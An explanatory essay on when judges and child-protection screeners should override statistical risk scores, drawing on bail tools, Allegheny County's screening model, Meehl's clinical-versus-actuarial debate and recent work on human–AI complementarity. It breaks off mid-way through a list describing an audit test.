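# When to override a predictive model in policy decisions, and how people learn to do it

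## Policy decisions, risk scores and the power to override

An override is a decision that departs from a predictive model's recommendation. Judges, child-protection workers and other officials make many decisions about individuals with access to such a model, a statistical or machine-learning system that uses records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. The official usually makes the final decision and has discretion to follow the model or depart from it. An override helps when the official knows something relevant that the model leaves out and gives it the right weight. It does harm when the official mistakenly believes this, and the two situations can feel much the same to the official.

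### Decisions that turn partly on a prediction

Bail is the standard example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must stay in jail unless they can pay a sum of money. Bail is legally meant to protect the community from further crime and to bring defendants back to court. Both purposes concern the future, so McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, treats the decision as essentially a prediction about the defendant. She describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant can lose a job after even a few days in jail, and is also more likely to be convicted, because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

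A call screener at a child-protection hotline faces the same kind of decision. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the screener either sends an investigator ("screens in" the report) or closes it ("screens out"). The screener must judge whether a child will come to harm if nobody visits. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, make more than 80 such decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) in its review of research on its own model.

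The prediction alone does not determine the right decision in either setting. How much risk of a missed hearing justifies jailing someone the law presumes innocent is a legal and moral question that can't be answered by collecting more data.

### From records to a score, and from a score to a recommendation

Some models are simple enough to work by hand. From March 2011 to July 2013, Kentucky scored defendants by adding up points from twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant who picked up a new charge while another case was pending (7 points), had earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), had a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and had no settled, verified local address (2) scored 13. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, so a single earlier felony conviction (1 point) would have moved this defendant from moderate to high. Judges saw the band but not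 the total.

Larger models apply the same principle to more data. To build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, analysts searched nearly 77,000 past referrals and 800 items of administrative data for patterns that tended to precede a judge's order removing the child from home within two years. Software applies those patterns to each new report and returns a score from 1 to 20. The Public Safety Assessment, a common bail tool, uses only nine factors, which its developers chose by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, which helps courts use the tool, lists the three outcomes it predicts: failure to appear, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime.

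A risk score becomes a recommendation only when somebody chooses a threshold and attaches an action to each side of it. Kentucky's legislature did this in June 2011, when it passed a law recommending no money bail for defendants in the low and moderate bands, without changing the points table. In the months before the law, 90 per cent of cases fell into those two bands, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of them. APPR stresses that the Public Safety Assessment does not produce recommendations by itself either. Local officials draw up a matrix that links scores to conditions of release, so two counties can respond differently to the same score.

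*X* stands for the recorded facts of a case, which the model uses and the decision-maker can also look up. *V* stands for private information, which the decision-maker can observe but the model cannot use. The outcome *Y* is 1 if the bad event would follow a lenient decision and 0 if it would not. The risk score estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of the bad event among cases with the same recorded facts. A decision-maker who made perfect use of both *X* and *V* would instead use P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *V*).

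On this account, an override makes sense when the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a court's threshold for detention is 20 per cent and a defendant's score is 30 per cent. If the judge learns something that properly lowers the probability to 25 per cent, the recommendation should still stand, even though the fact is relevant. If it lowers the probability to 10 per cent, the judge should override.

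Real cases don't fit the notation exactly. For a judge, *V* can include the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing, mental health, the arresting officer's report and statements from lawyers and victims. APPR lists all of these as information that judges typically have in addition to the score. *X* is shared only in principle. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to much the same administrative records, but they didn't have time to read and make sense of them all. So a model can add something even when it uses no information that the official lacks.

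*Y* also needs scrutiny, because the recorded outcome is a proxy for what people care about. Allegheny's model predicts court-ordered removal, which is not the same as harm to a child. An early version also predicted whether a family would be reported again, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

### Two ways to be wrong

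A case that the decision-maker treats as dangerous is usually called a "positive". So there are two kinds of correct decision and two kinds of error.

| Decision | The bad outcome would follow leniency (*Y* = 1) | It would not follow (*Y* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive: detain, or investigate | Correct: an investigator reaches a child in danger | **False positive:** a defendant who would have come to court sits in jail |
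| Lenient: release, or screen out | **False negative:** a screener closes the report and the child comes to harm | Correct: a defendant goes home and returns for trial |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a false negative does harm *a* and a false positive does harm *b*, then for a person whose probability of the bad outcome is *p*, the expected harm is *pa* from leniency and (1 − *p*)*b* from restriction, so restriction does less expected harm when *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who thinks a missed case of abuse is nine times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate at any probability above 10 per cent. If they think the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A legislature or agency that sets a threshold therefore takes a position on how bad one error is relative to the other, even if it doesn't state that position.

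Allegheny adopted its tool with both errors in mind. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that before 2016, screeners sent investigators out on nearly half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county, which runs the model and has an interest in its reputation, takes this as evidence of poor and inconsistent decisions, and is probably right in large part. But the model calculated these risk levels from *X*, and screeners may have based some of the decisions that didn't match the risk levels on something a caller said. The figures alone don't show which of those decisions were mistaken.

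Errors are also hard to count because, as McKay points out, a mistake comes to light only after a lenient decision. The court has a record when a released defendant fails to appear, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have turned up. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and it makes it harder for officials to learn from their own cases and for anyone to evaluate those officials.

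### Who has the last word

An official and a model can share a decision in four ways. The official can decide alone, with no score. The model can advise, giving the official a score and perhaps a recommendation before the official decides. The model can set a default, which takes effect unless somebody overrides it. Or the model can decide alone, under a rule that leaves no discretion. The economist Alex Albright, whose work McKay describes, uses a similar spectrum but divides the middle by whether officials receive only a prediction or a prediction with a recommendation.

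Bail courts mostly treat the model's score as advice. Under the Public Safety Assessment, the judge makes the final decision and must base it on the law and all the evidence. A 2011 Kentucky statute moved the state's courts part of the way towards following the score by default. Albright found that lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent for defendants just under the cut-off, with no change in how the model scored them.

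Allegheny's hotline combines two of the arrangements. When the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the software sets the default decision to screen-in. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it sets the default to screen-out. In both cases the screener sees a label, "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol", instead of the number. In all other cases, the score is only advice. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In the tool's early period, they overrode about a quarter of the screen-ins that county policy called mandatory. The score is used only for screening, and the investigator who visits the family never sees it.

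### The contest between clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were debating whether people or formulas predict better long before courts had software. In 1954 Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed roughly twenty comparisons and found that simple statistical rules did as well as trained clinicians, or better, in nearly all of them. "Clinical" became the name for any prediction that a person reaches by informal thought, whether or not a clinic is involved. Grove and Meehl later defined the two methods precisely in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*. Both start from data about a person, such as test results, life history or an interviewer's ratings. In the clinical method somebody thinks the data over, sometimes with colleagues, while in the mechanical method an equation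 or other fixed procedure combines them.

The best-known comparison of clinical and mechanical prediction is a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000). *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* pooled studies that compared the accuracy of the two methods in predicting human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and clinical prediction did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, which made up more than a third of the studies in every analysis, the two methods performed about equally well. The advantage of mechanical prediction held across different kinds of task, judge and data, regardless of how much experience the judges had.

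This is a strong case against relying on unaided experts, but a much weaker one against giving officials discretion to override a formula. The meta-analysis compares a formula's predictions with those of people working without it, whereas an official with the power to override sees the formula's answer before deciding whether to depart from it. Even if the formula does better on average, people may do better in a recognisable minority of cases. Meehl allowed for such cases, giving the example of a man whose broken leg will keep him from the cinema whatever his past habits predict.

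However, Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did relatively less well when the data included an interview. This should temper the case for discretion, because experts would be expected to do best with an interview if their value came from the impressions they form face to face. Having private information is evidently different from using it well, and the older comparisons of experts and models did not measure the two separately.

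### How widely governments use these tools

The broadest official figures come from the US Office of Management and Budget's inventory of artificial intelligence. The 2025 inventory, the most recent, lists 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory counts predictive modelling alongside other categories, such as chatbots and text summaries, so the total doesn't show how many risk scores are in use. It also leaves out the state courts and county agencies that handle most bail and child-protection cases.

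Risk assessment tools are well established in bail decisions. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) described algorithms as widely used across criminal justice. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it too. APPR says it is used for hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. *National Tools*, by the campaign group Movement Alliance Project, covered all pretrial tools and found that over 60 per cent of the US population lived in a jurisdiction that used one. Its research dates from 2019 and 2020, and some jurisdictions will have changed their practice since.

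Child protection is at an earlier stage. Most US agencies still depend on questionnaires that a caseworker fills in and adds up by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds much of this work. The Administration held a meeting on predictive models in December 2025. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that of the 21 state and local agencies that came, only those from California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania had counties using the models.

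The federal government wants wider use of predictive models in child welfare. According to the federal issue brief, manual tools predict poorly, and a study in California gives that claim some support. Of the children a predictive model put in its highest-risk group, 74.9 per cent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 per cent of an equally large group that the state's manual tool picked out. But the study compared the model with a questionnaire, not with a caseworker's judgement, and entry into foster care is partly the agency's own decision.

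*Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), a funding notice from the Administration for Children and Families, offered $6 million for ten three-year projects and listed hotline intake among the uses of most interest. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the recipients as eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, with projects due to start on September 30. Some of the projects deal with foster placements or paperwork rather than the decision to investigate. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, the agency's head, Alex Adams, said that every project was about "decision support, not decision making". The notice requires each grantee to plan how to set and evaluate its risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides".

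## Comparative advantage and complementarity

A person and a model show complementarity when the two together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) requires the pair's loss, a measure of error, to be lower than the person's and lower than the model's. People can easily confuse this with the weaker claim that they decide better with a model than without one. Suppose officials get 700 decisions in 1,000 right by themselves, the model would get 800 right, and officials who see its score get 760 right. The model has helped the officials, but when they have the final say, they still get 40 fewer decisions right than the model would alone.

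*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) points out that averages can also suggest complementarity where no individual achieves it. Suppose one official is right 60 per cent of the time, a colleague 90 per cent and the model 80 per cent. If the first official copies the model and the colleague ignores it, their average accuracy rises from 75 to 85 per cent, which is higher than the model's. But neither official outperforms both the model and their own unaided judgement, because the first only matches the model and the colleague's accuracy has not changed.

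Yes-or-no decisions leave less room for complementarity than estimates do. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contrasts complementarity with reliance, in which the final answer must match either the person's or the model's. A person and a model estimating a number can settle on a figure that neither started with, but a judge who disagrees with a model about whether to release someone must choose one of the two answers. Almost any gain therefore has to come from choosing the right answer in each case.

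### Better on average, worse in some cases

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 1,000 cases, and the person has private information in 100 of them:

| Kind of case | Cases | Model right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has private information | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| All others | 900 | 740 | 610 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 700 |

If the person decides exactly those 100 cases and the model decides the rest, together they get 90 + 740 = 830 right. This is an example of complementarity, even though the person is ten percentage points less accurate than the model overall.

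Now suppose the person also takes over 200 of the other cases, picked at random. The person is right in about 68 per cent of these and the model in about 82 per cent, so the pair makes 29 fewer correct decisions and its total falls to about 801. The person was right to take over the first 100 cases, but taking over these 200 removes almost all of the benefit. With another eight such cases, the pair would do no better than the model alone.

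A well-chosen set of overrides can still include mistakes. The net gain of 30 in the first row could come from 30 good overrides and no bad ones, or from 40 good and 10 bad. A bad result in one case therefore doesn't show that the person should have left that kind of case to the model.

In economics, people have a comparative advantage in whatever they do relatively best, even if someone else does it better. To justify an override, the person must be more accurate than the model in that kind of case. If the person were right 75 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent, substituting the person's answers would lower accuracy, even if the gap were wider in most other cases.

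In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child-welfare call workers had a useful advantage over their software, which had displayed some miscalculated scores. Workers were more likely to override a mandatory screen-in if the correct score would not have triggered one. When the software showed a score more than 12 points too low, they still sent an investigator as often as they did for reports marked mandatory. They seem to have spotted many of the faulty scores by using other information about the family.

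People who reason differently from a model but have no extra information appear to add much less. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) combined the predictions of online workers with those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The combination was only marginally more accurate than either source alone. One explanation the paper offers is that the workers lacked information a judge would have in court. They also had no experience of criminal justice, so it's hard to draw conclusions about judges.

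*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests asking whether human judgement can improve on the best model an agency can deploy. Comparing averages is often the wrong test for an agency.

### How far a private fact should move the score

Odds make it easier than probabilities do to check whether a private fact is strong enough to justify an override. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a risk of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

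odds given *X* and *V* = odds given *X* × [P(*V* | *Y* = 1, *X*) ÷ P(*V* | *Y* = 0, *X*)]

The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio. Among people with the same recorded facts, it compares how common the private fact is in those who would go on to have the bad outcome with how common it is in those who would not. An override still makes sense only if the revised odds cross the threshold, also expressed as odds.

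If the score is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50, the odds must rise from 3/7 to more than 1, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 7/3, or about 2.33. If the score is 0.05, the ratio must exceed 19. The same arithmetic applies to leniency. In the earlier bail example, the risk had to fall from 30 per cent to below 20, which requires a ratio below 0.58. A fact that lowers the risk only to 25 per cent has a ratio of 0.78, so it would not change the decision.

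The phrase "with the same recorded facts" is easy to overlook. Suppose a judge has noticed that defendants without a job miss court more often, and that across all defendants, being out of work multiplies the odds of a missed hearing by 2.5. The model has no employment data, but it counts past missed hearings, and people without jobs tend to have more of them. Among defendants with the same score, being out of work therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The correct revision raises a risk of 0.30 to 0.34, well below the threshold of 0.50. A judge who multiplies the odds by 2.5 gets 0.52 and overrides the model.

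This mistake is called double counting. The judge is right that unemployment matters and that the model has no record of it, but adds it to a score that already largely reflects it.

Agreement between a person and a model can be much stronger evidence when each draws on separate information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent. If the doctor and the model draw on independent evidence, two flags raise it to 83.1 per cent. If both read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds no information.

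### Added information and errors in combining it

Amin and colleagues turn this contrast into a general theory of when a model helps. They define the value of information as how much it would reduce expected loss if used as well as possible. The model's marginal value is the further reduction available to someone who already has the person's information. A model with an excellent record can have almost no marginal value if its accuracy comes from evidence the person also has.

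Their first theorem sets this value against the person's mistakes:

improvement over the person alone = marginal value of the model's information − penalty for misusing it

If the loss is squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's estimate and the best estimate based on both sources. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person does worse with the model than without it. The theorem overestimates how well people do alone, because it assumes they make perfect use of what they know. Real officials don't, so a model might also help by correcting mistakes they would have made without it.

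Amin and colleagues need to specify a mistake to determine when the penalty is the larger effect. They choose correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Experiments with radiologists have also detected this mistake. They treat the available evidence as many small cues, and the person sees some of these while the model uses some. The overlap is the share of the model's cues that the person already has.

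Suppose that the person's information and the model's are equally precise, that each is as informative as what was known about such cases beforehand, and that the overlap is two thirds. In suitable units, their formulas give an expected squared error of 0.500 for the person working without the model. Perfect use of both sources would reduce it to 0.455, but someone who ignores the overlap reduces it only to 0.481, missing more than half of the possible improvement. With an overlap of four fifths, perfect use would give an error of 0.474, while ignoring the overlap would give 0.511, which is worse than the 0.500 the person would get without the model.

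In the theory, complementarity is possible only when the model's precision lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the model does harm. Above the upper one, the model does better by itself, because the person's double counting reduces accuracy more than their own information improves it. In the example with an overlap of two thirds, the model must be between about 0.67 and 1.11 times as precise as the person. The range narrows as overlap grows and disappears at three quarters. If the overlap is less than one half, there is no lower threshold, and even a weak model helps.

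So the same score could help one official and harm another. A judge's information overlaps heavily with the model's if the judge has just read the defendant's criminal record and the score is built mainly from that record. The overlap is small for a hotline screener who had no time to open the family's files.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if models keep improving and people don't get better at using them, but their set-up doesn't fully support this. A model in that set-up can never become more precise than the recorded cues allow, so the upper threshold may be out of reach where records are sparse and officials see a great deal that nobody writes down. They also find that a person who combined the two sources perfectly would always add something. These results are only theoretical so far, and applying the thresholds to a court would first require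 measuring the overlap there.

### When nobody knows how good the model is

The person in that theory neglects overlap but knows how accurate the model is. Officials often don't, particularly when a tool is new or comes from another jurisdiction. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who knows how their own estimates relate to the truth and can compare them with the model's, but knows only that the model's relation to the truth meets some minimum. They ask whether this person can use the model in a way that is guaranteed to do no worse than ignoring it, whatever its true quality within those limits, and that does better in at least some cases.

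If the decision-maker knew the model's quality, any useful information beyond their own would be enough. Without that knowledge, the guarantee depends largely on how the two sets of errors are related. Errors are negatively correlated if the model tends to come out too low where the person comes out too high. The person can then take three steps:

1. Work out what estimate to expect from the model, given their own.
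2. Subtract that from the model's actual estimate.
3. Move their own estimate by a small fraction of the difference.

When the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the difference is guaranteed to point towards the truth on average. In an even more cautious version for yes-or-no decisions, the person reverses their own decision only if a deliberately pessimistic reading of the evidence favours doing so.

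This is much harder when the person's errors and the model's are positively correlated, because the two then tend to be wrong together. Byun and Wilder prove that their method guarantees an improvement only if γ is less than δ × *N*. Here γ is the largest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) that might exist between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest covariance the person is willing to assume between the model's estimates and the truth, and *N* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise. If a quarter of the variation is noise, γ has to be less than a quarter of δ. A more accurate person has a smaller *N*, which lowers the limit on γ and makes it harder to find a safe use for the model.

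In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) prove a related result for rules that combine two answers according to each party's confidence. Such rules can beat the better party only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a certain level. Guo and colleagues also say that teams fail to beat the better party in 70 per cent of studies. Their proof doesn't cover discussions in which the parties come up with new answers.

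To find out which kind of correlation is usual, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96. On predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments, it was 0.22. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian reduced these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Of the 12 combinations of task and instruction, only the one that produced −0.34 had a negative correlation, and the gain in accuracy was slight even in that case.

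These results may be too pessimistic for public decisions. Forecasters and language models read much the same public material, while an official who has spoken to a family knows things that no database contains. But Byun and Wilder's method assumes that decision-makers know how accurate their own predictions are, and selective labels make this hard for judges to learn.

### Should the more accurate model decide alone?

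The argument for taking away discretion altogether runs like this:

1. The decision should go to whichever party makes fewer costly errors about the outcome that the model predicts.
2. On average, the model makes fewer such errors than the person.
3. The person cannot pick out in advance any kind of case in which they would do better than the model.
4. Therefore no policy of overriding would reduce errors, and the model should decide alone.

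Evidence from bail decisions gives the second premise good support. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a way around the selective-labels problem that relies on courts assigning some defendants to judges more or less at random. Researchers start with the defendants whom lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. They use the model to choose which of these defendants to jail until the detention rate matches that of stricter judges, then compare the remaining crime with the crime recorded under the stricter judges. This comparison shows that models predict risk much more accurately than judges do.

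The third premise is false when the person has private information. In the example with 1,000 cases, the first two premises are true, but the person can recognise the 100 cases in which they do better. Letting the model decide alone would result in 30 fewer correct decisions.

However, private information alone does not defeat the argument. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine two courts in which the judge sees something the model doesn't. In one court, the judge is right whenever the judge and the model disagree. In the other, the judge always draws the wrong inference, and a model given the same extra information would still disagree with the judge. Someone who wants the model to decide alone can accept that judges have private information and say that most courts resemble the second. They could even allow that officials do better than the model in some cases, as long as officials can't tell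 which. As the example showed, an official who rightly takes over 100 cases and wrongly takes over 200 gets almost exactly the same overall result as the model alone. The dispute is therefore about whether officials can recognise the cases in which they do better, and more evidence of the model's average accuracy won't settle it.

### Predictions and payoffs

The first premise faces another objection, which would hold even if the official had no private information about risk. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates prediction, which estimates the state of the world, from judgement, defined narrowly as working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. A bank will refuse a card payment it knows is fraudulent, but if it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a thief through.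 Similarly, if a model reports a 33.3 per cent chance that a mass in a patient's liver is malignant, somebody must still decide whether that justifies an invasive examination.

For a bail judge, judgement in this sense means deciding how harmful a wrongful release (*a*) and a needless detention (*b*) are, which sets the threshold *b*/(*a* + *b*). A threshold of 20 per cent treats a wrongful release as four times as bad as a needless detention. Suppose a defendant with a score of 30 per cent is the only carer of a small child, and the judge thinks this makes needless detention twice as harmful as usual. The threshold for this defendant rises to 2/(4 + 2), or 33 per cent, so release is now the better choice even though the judge accepts the score. An evaluation that counted only missed hearings would count the harm from this override but not its benefit. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this kind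 of error omitted payoff bias. They consider it a greater danger in sentencing, where remorse and culpability matter, than in bail, where the law focuses more narrowly on risk.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily make this kind of judgement less valuable. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the two are complements when working out the payoffs for every possible state is too laborious, but not so laborious that nobody would work out any. A prediction then shows which state to think through. If judgement is quick and reliable, people would consider several states anyway, and prediction becomes a partial substitute for it. The model assumes that only humans can exercise judgement. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) finds that computer tools in general may or may not complement judgement, depending on the type of judgement.

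### Tools built to be followed

Ludwig and Mullainathan call the question of when to follow a model "the override problem". The model has a "longer" dataset, with far more past cases than any judge will see, while the judge has a "wider" one, with more facts about the case at hand. They argue that solving the problem would mean helping judges use their own information well and learn where they have a comparative advantage. A common approach in practice has instead been to assume that people should follow the model as often as possible. Ludwig and Mullainathan see this assumption behind the term "algorithm aversion", which behavioural scientists use for people's reluctance to accept a model's recommendations.

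Their explanation is that developers have not had to do better. Courts often buy tools from outside vendors, who know more about the product than the courts do and may have different interests. Few tools are properly evaluated before courts use them, and no regulator requires it, whereas a new drug has to pass randomised trials. In medicine, by contrast, researchers who tested several ways of presenting a model's output to doctors found a combination of doctor and model that diagnosed better than either alone.

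Weak incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Ludwig and Mullainathan also say that nobody fully understands when people and models do better together, so a court that asked for a tool designed around its judges' strengths might not find anyone able to build it. The work would require data on what judges see that is missing from the models' inputs. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest courtroom transcripts and video as sources.

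New York City's experience shows why such data would be useful. A tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan's team helped build recommended release for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white defendants. Judges actually released white defendants at a rate three percentage points higher than Black defendants. We can't tell from the release figures alone how much of that gap came from relevant private information and how much from error or bias.

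## Information that lies outside the training data

Whether officials can tell when they will do better than a model depends on what kind of information they have. The standard example is Paul Meehl's. Suppose a man has gone to the cinema on nine Fridays out of ten, so a formula based on his habits gives a 90 per cent chance that he will go this Friday. An observer knows that he broke his leg this morning. The argument for overriding the formula has four premises:

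1. The formula's 90 per cent describes Fridays that share the same recorded facts.
2. The observer knows a further fact, the broken leg, that the formula does not use.
3. People who have just broken a leg almost never go to the cinema, whatever their habits.
4. The observer is very unlikely to be wrong about the leg.

It follows that the observer should expect the man to stay at home.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If a broken leg cuts the chance from 90 per cent to 2 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1/441. The judge in the earlier bail example needed only a ratio below 0.58 to justify release. People can believe in such a large effect without statistics because everyone understands how a broken leg keeps people at home. Officials seldom have a fact whose effect is this large and well understood.

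Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, accepted the argument but replied that people identify too many broken-leg exceptions. When clinicians could override a formula, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. The three authors thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding less often, but said nobody had studied this adequately.

False sightings are especially harmful when real exceptions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,010 cases contain a real broken leg that makes the model wrong, and that the model is right in 80 per cent of the other 1,000. An official who spots nine of the ten gains nine correct decisions. If the same official also imagines a broken leg in 5 per cent of the ordinary cases, the 50 extra overrides turn 40 correct decisions into mistakes and correct 10 mistakes. The official then makes 21 fewer correct decisions than the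 model alone. To outperform the model, they would have to imagine broken legs in fewer than 1.5 per cent of ordinary cases. So Meehl could, without contradicting himself, defend the override in his example and sign a paper warning against overrides in general.

### What a model's data can leave out

Officials can have at least five different grounds for doubting a score, and an override isn't the best remedy for all of them.

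Some facts are never entered in a database. For example, a defendant's sister might tell the judge that she has taken the day of the hearing off work and will drive him to court. Court records have no field for this, so only someone in the room can take it into account.

Other facts are recorded but occur too rarely for a model to learn how they affect risk. A child's health records might show that she depends on a ventilator at home, which makes even brief neglect dangerous. By the usual formula for sampling error, analysts need about 138 cases to estimate a risk of 10 per cent to within five percentage points, and a county may have had only three or four such children. An official who understands what a ventilator does can reason about the danger, much as Meehl's observer can reason about the broken leg.

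The world can also change after the training data end. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the developers of Allegheny County's tool trained it on referrals from April 2010 to July 2014, and the county began using it in August 2016. Suppose a court starts texting defendants a reminder the day before each hearing. If the reminders work, an older model will overestimate almost everybody's risk of missing a hearing. Individual overrides would correct this poorly, because each judge would have to guess the size of the change. The court would do better to recalculate the scores from recent cases.

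When the inputs contain errors, an official may be right to doubt the score even without private information. For the first few months after Allegheny's launch, the software showed a score of 0 for newborns on a scale that starts at 1, so a screener could see that something was wrong. But a faulty input can also produce a believable score, which the official will probably catch only by checking the original records.

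Finally, a model may accurately predict something other than what the agency cares about. Allegheny's model, for instance, predicts removal from home rather than harm. Suppose a caller says that a babysitter leaves a toddler alone for hours while the parents are at work. The danger is serious, but a court is unlikely to remove a child whose parents will dismiss the babysitter once they find out. A low score may therefore be correct about removal, but the screener should still send someone to investigate. More data on past removals would only make the prediction of removal more precise.

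### Four tests for extenuating information

Extenuating information is private information that, properly weighed, should change the decision the score points to. Four questions help to identify it:

1. Do the recorded facts already stand in for it?
2. Does it predict the outcome among people with the same recorded facts?
3. Can the official observe it reliably?
4. Does it come up often enough to matter?

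The first two overlap. If the records already capture most of what a fact implies, as they did with unemployment in the earlier example, the fact will predict little among people with the same score. Asking about the records separately is still useful because an official can often find out what goes into a model, but rarely has figures on which other facts would improve its predictions.

A trait that predicts well can be much less useful when people observe it unreliably. Suppose 40 per cent of defendants who would miss court have some trait, compared with 10 per cent of those who would attend. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the trait raises a risk of 30 per cent to 63 per cent. But suppose a judge notices the trait in 70 per cent of the people who have it and mistakenly sees it in 30 per cent of the people who don't. The judge will then think they see it in 46 per cent of those who would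 miss court and 34 per cent of those who would attend. The likelihood ratio for the judge's observation is only 1.35, which raises the risk from 30 per cent to 37 per cent.

How often exceptions occur matters more for policies than for single cases. Meehl's observer should act on the broken leg however rare broken legs are. But an agency deciding whether to grant discretion, or what to train its staff to look for, has to weigh the benefit of acting on real exceptions against the harm of acting on false ones.

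A defendant's demeanour probably fails these tests. It isn't in the records, and the judge sees it at every hearing. But a nervous or sullen manner may have more to do with a night in a cell than with whether the person will return to court, and two judges may read the same face differently. Because every defendant has a demeanour, a judge who trusts unreliable impressions could wrongly override the model for any of them. Judges should give these impressions little weight without evidence that they predict missed hearings among defendants with the same score.

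A new job is harder to assess. It may be too recent for any database, although a history of steady work probably shows up indirectly in a clean court record. It gives the defendant a reason to stay in town, but also a reason to skip a hearing that clashes with a shift. The judge can verify the job by asking for a letter from the employer. If the net effect is a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the job lowers a 23 per cent risk to just under 20 per cent, but a 30 per cent risk only to about 26 per cent. With a release threshold of 20 per cent, a new job would therefore justify release only in a close case.

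A new allegation to a hotline is a better reason to depart from the score, since no administrative record can contain what a caller saw this morning. However, every referral in the training data also began with a call, so the score already accounts for someone being worried enough to call. The screener should adjust it only for what distinguishes this call from the usual one. A teacher's description of what she saw should count for more than a rumour passed on by a relative in a custody dispute. Screeners have no discretion over some of the most serious allegations. In Allegheny, regulations require them to send an investigator if the call concerns bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the score.

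### Comparing decisions on cases that look alike

An agency can test whether its staff use information that a model lacks, even if the agency has no record of that information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) first shows why comparing the accuracy of staff and model can't answer this question. In the paper's example, an outcome depends on one recorded fact and one that only the expert knows. A formula uses the recorded fact precisely. The expert uses both facts, but considers only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some random error. Judges' moods are one source of such error, and the paper cites a finding that judges give longer juvenile sentences after the Louisiana State University football team unexpectedly loses. The formula can be much more accurate than the expert, even though the expert's prediction contains information that no formula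 restricted to the recorded fact could supply.

Their test starts from the assumption that the expert has nothing to add. In symbols, the outcome *Y* is independent of the expert's decision once we know *X*. An analyst can check this in four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
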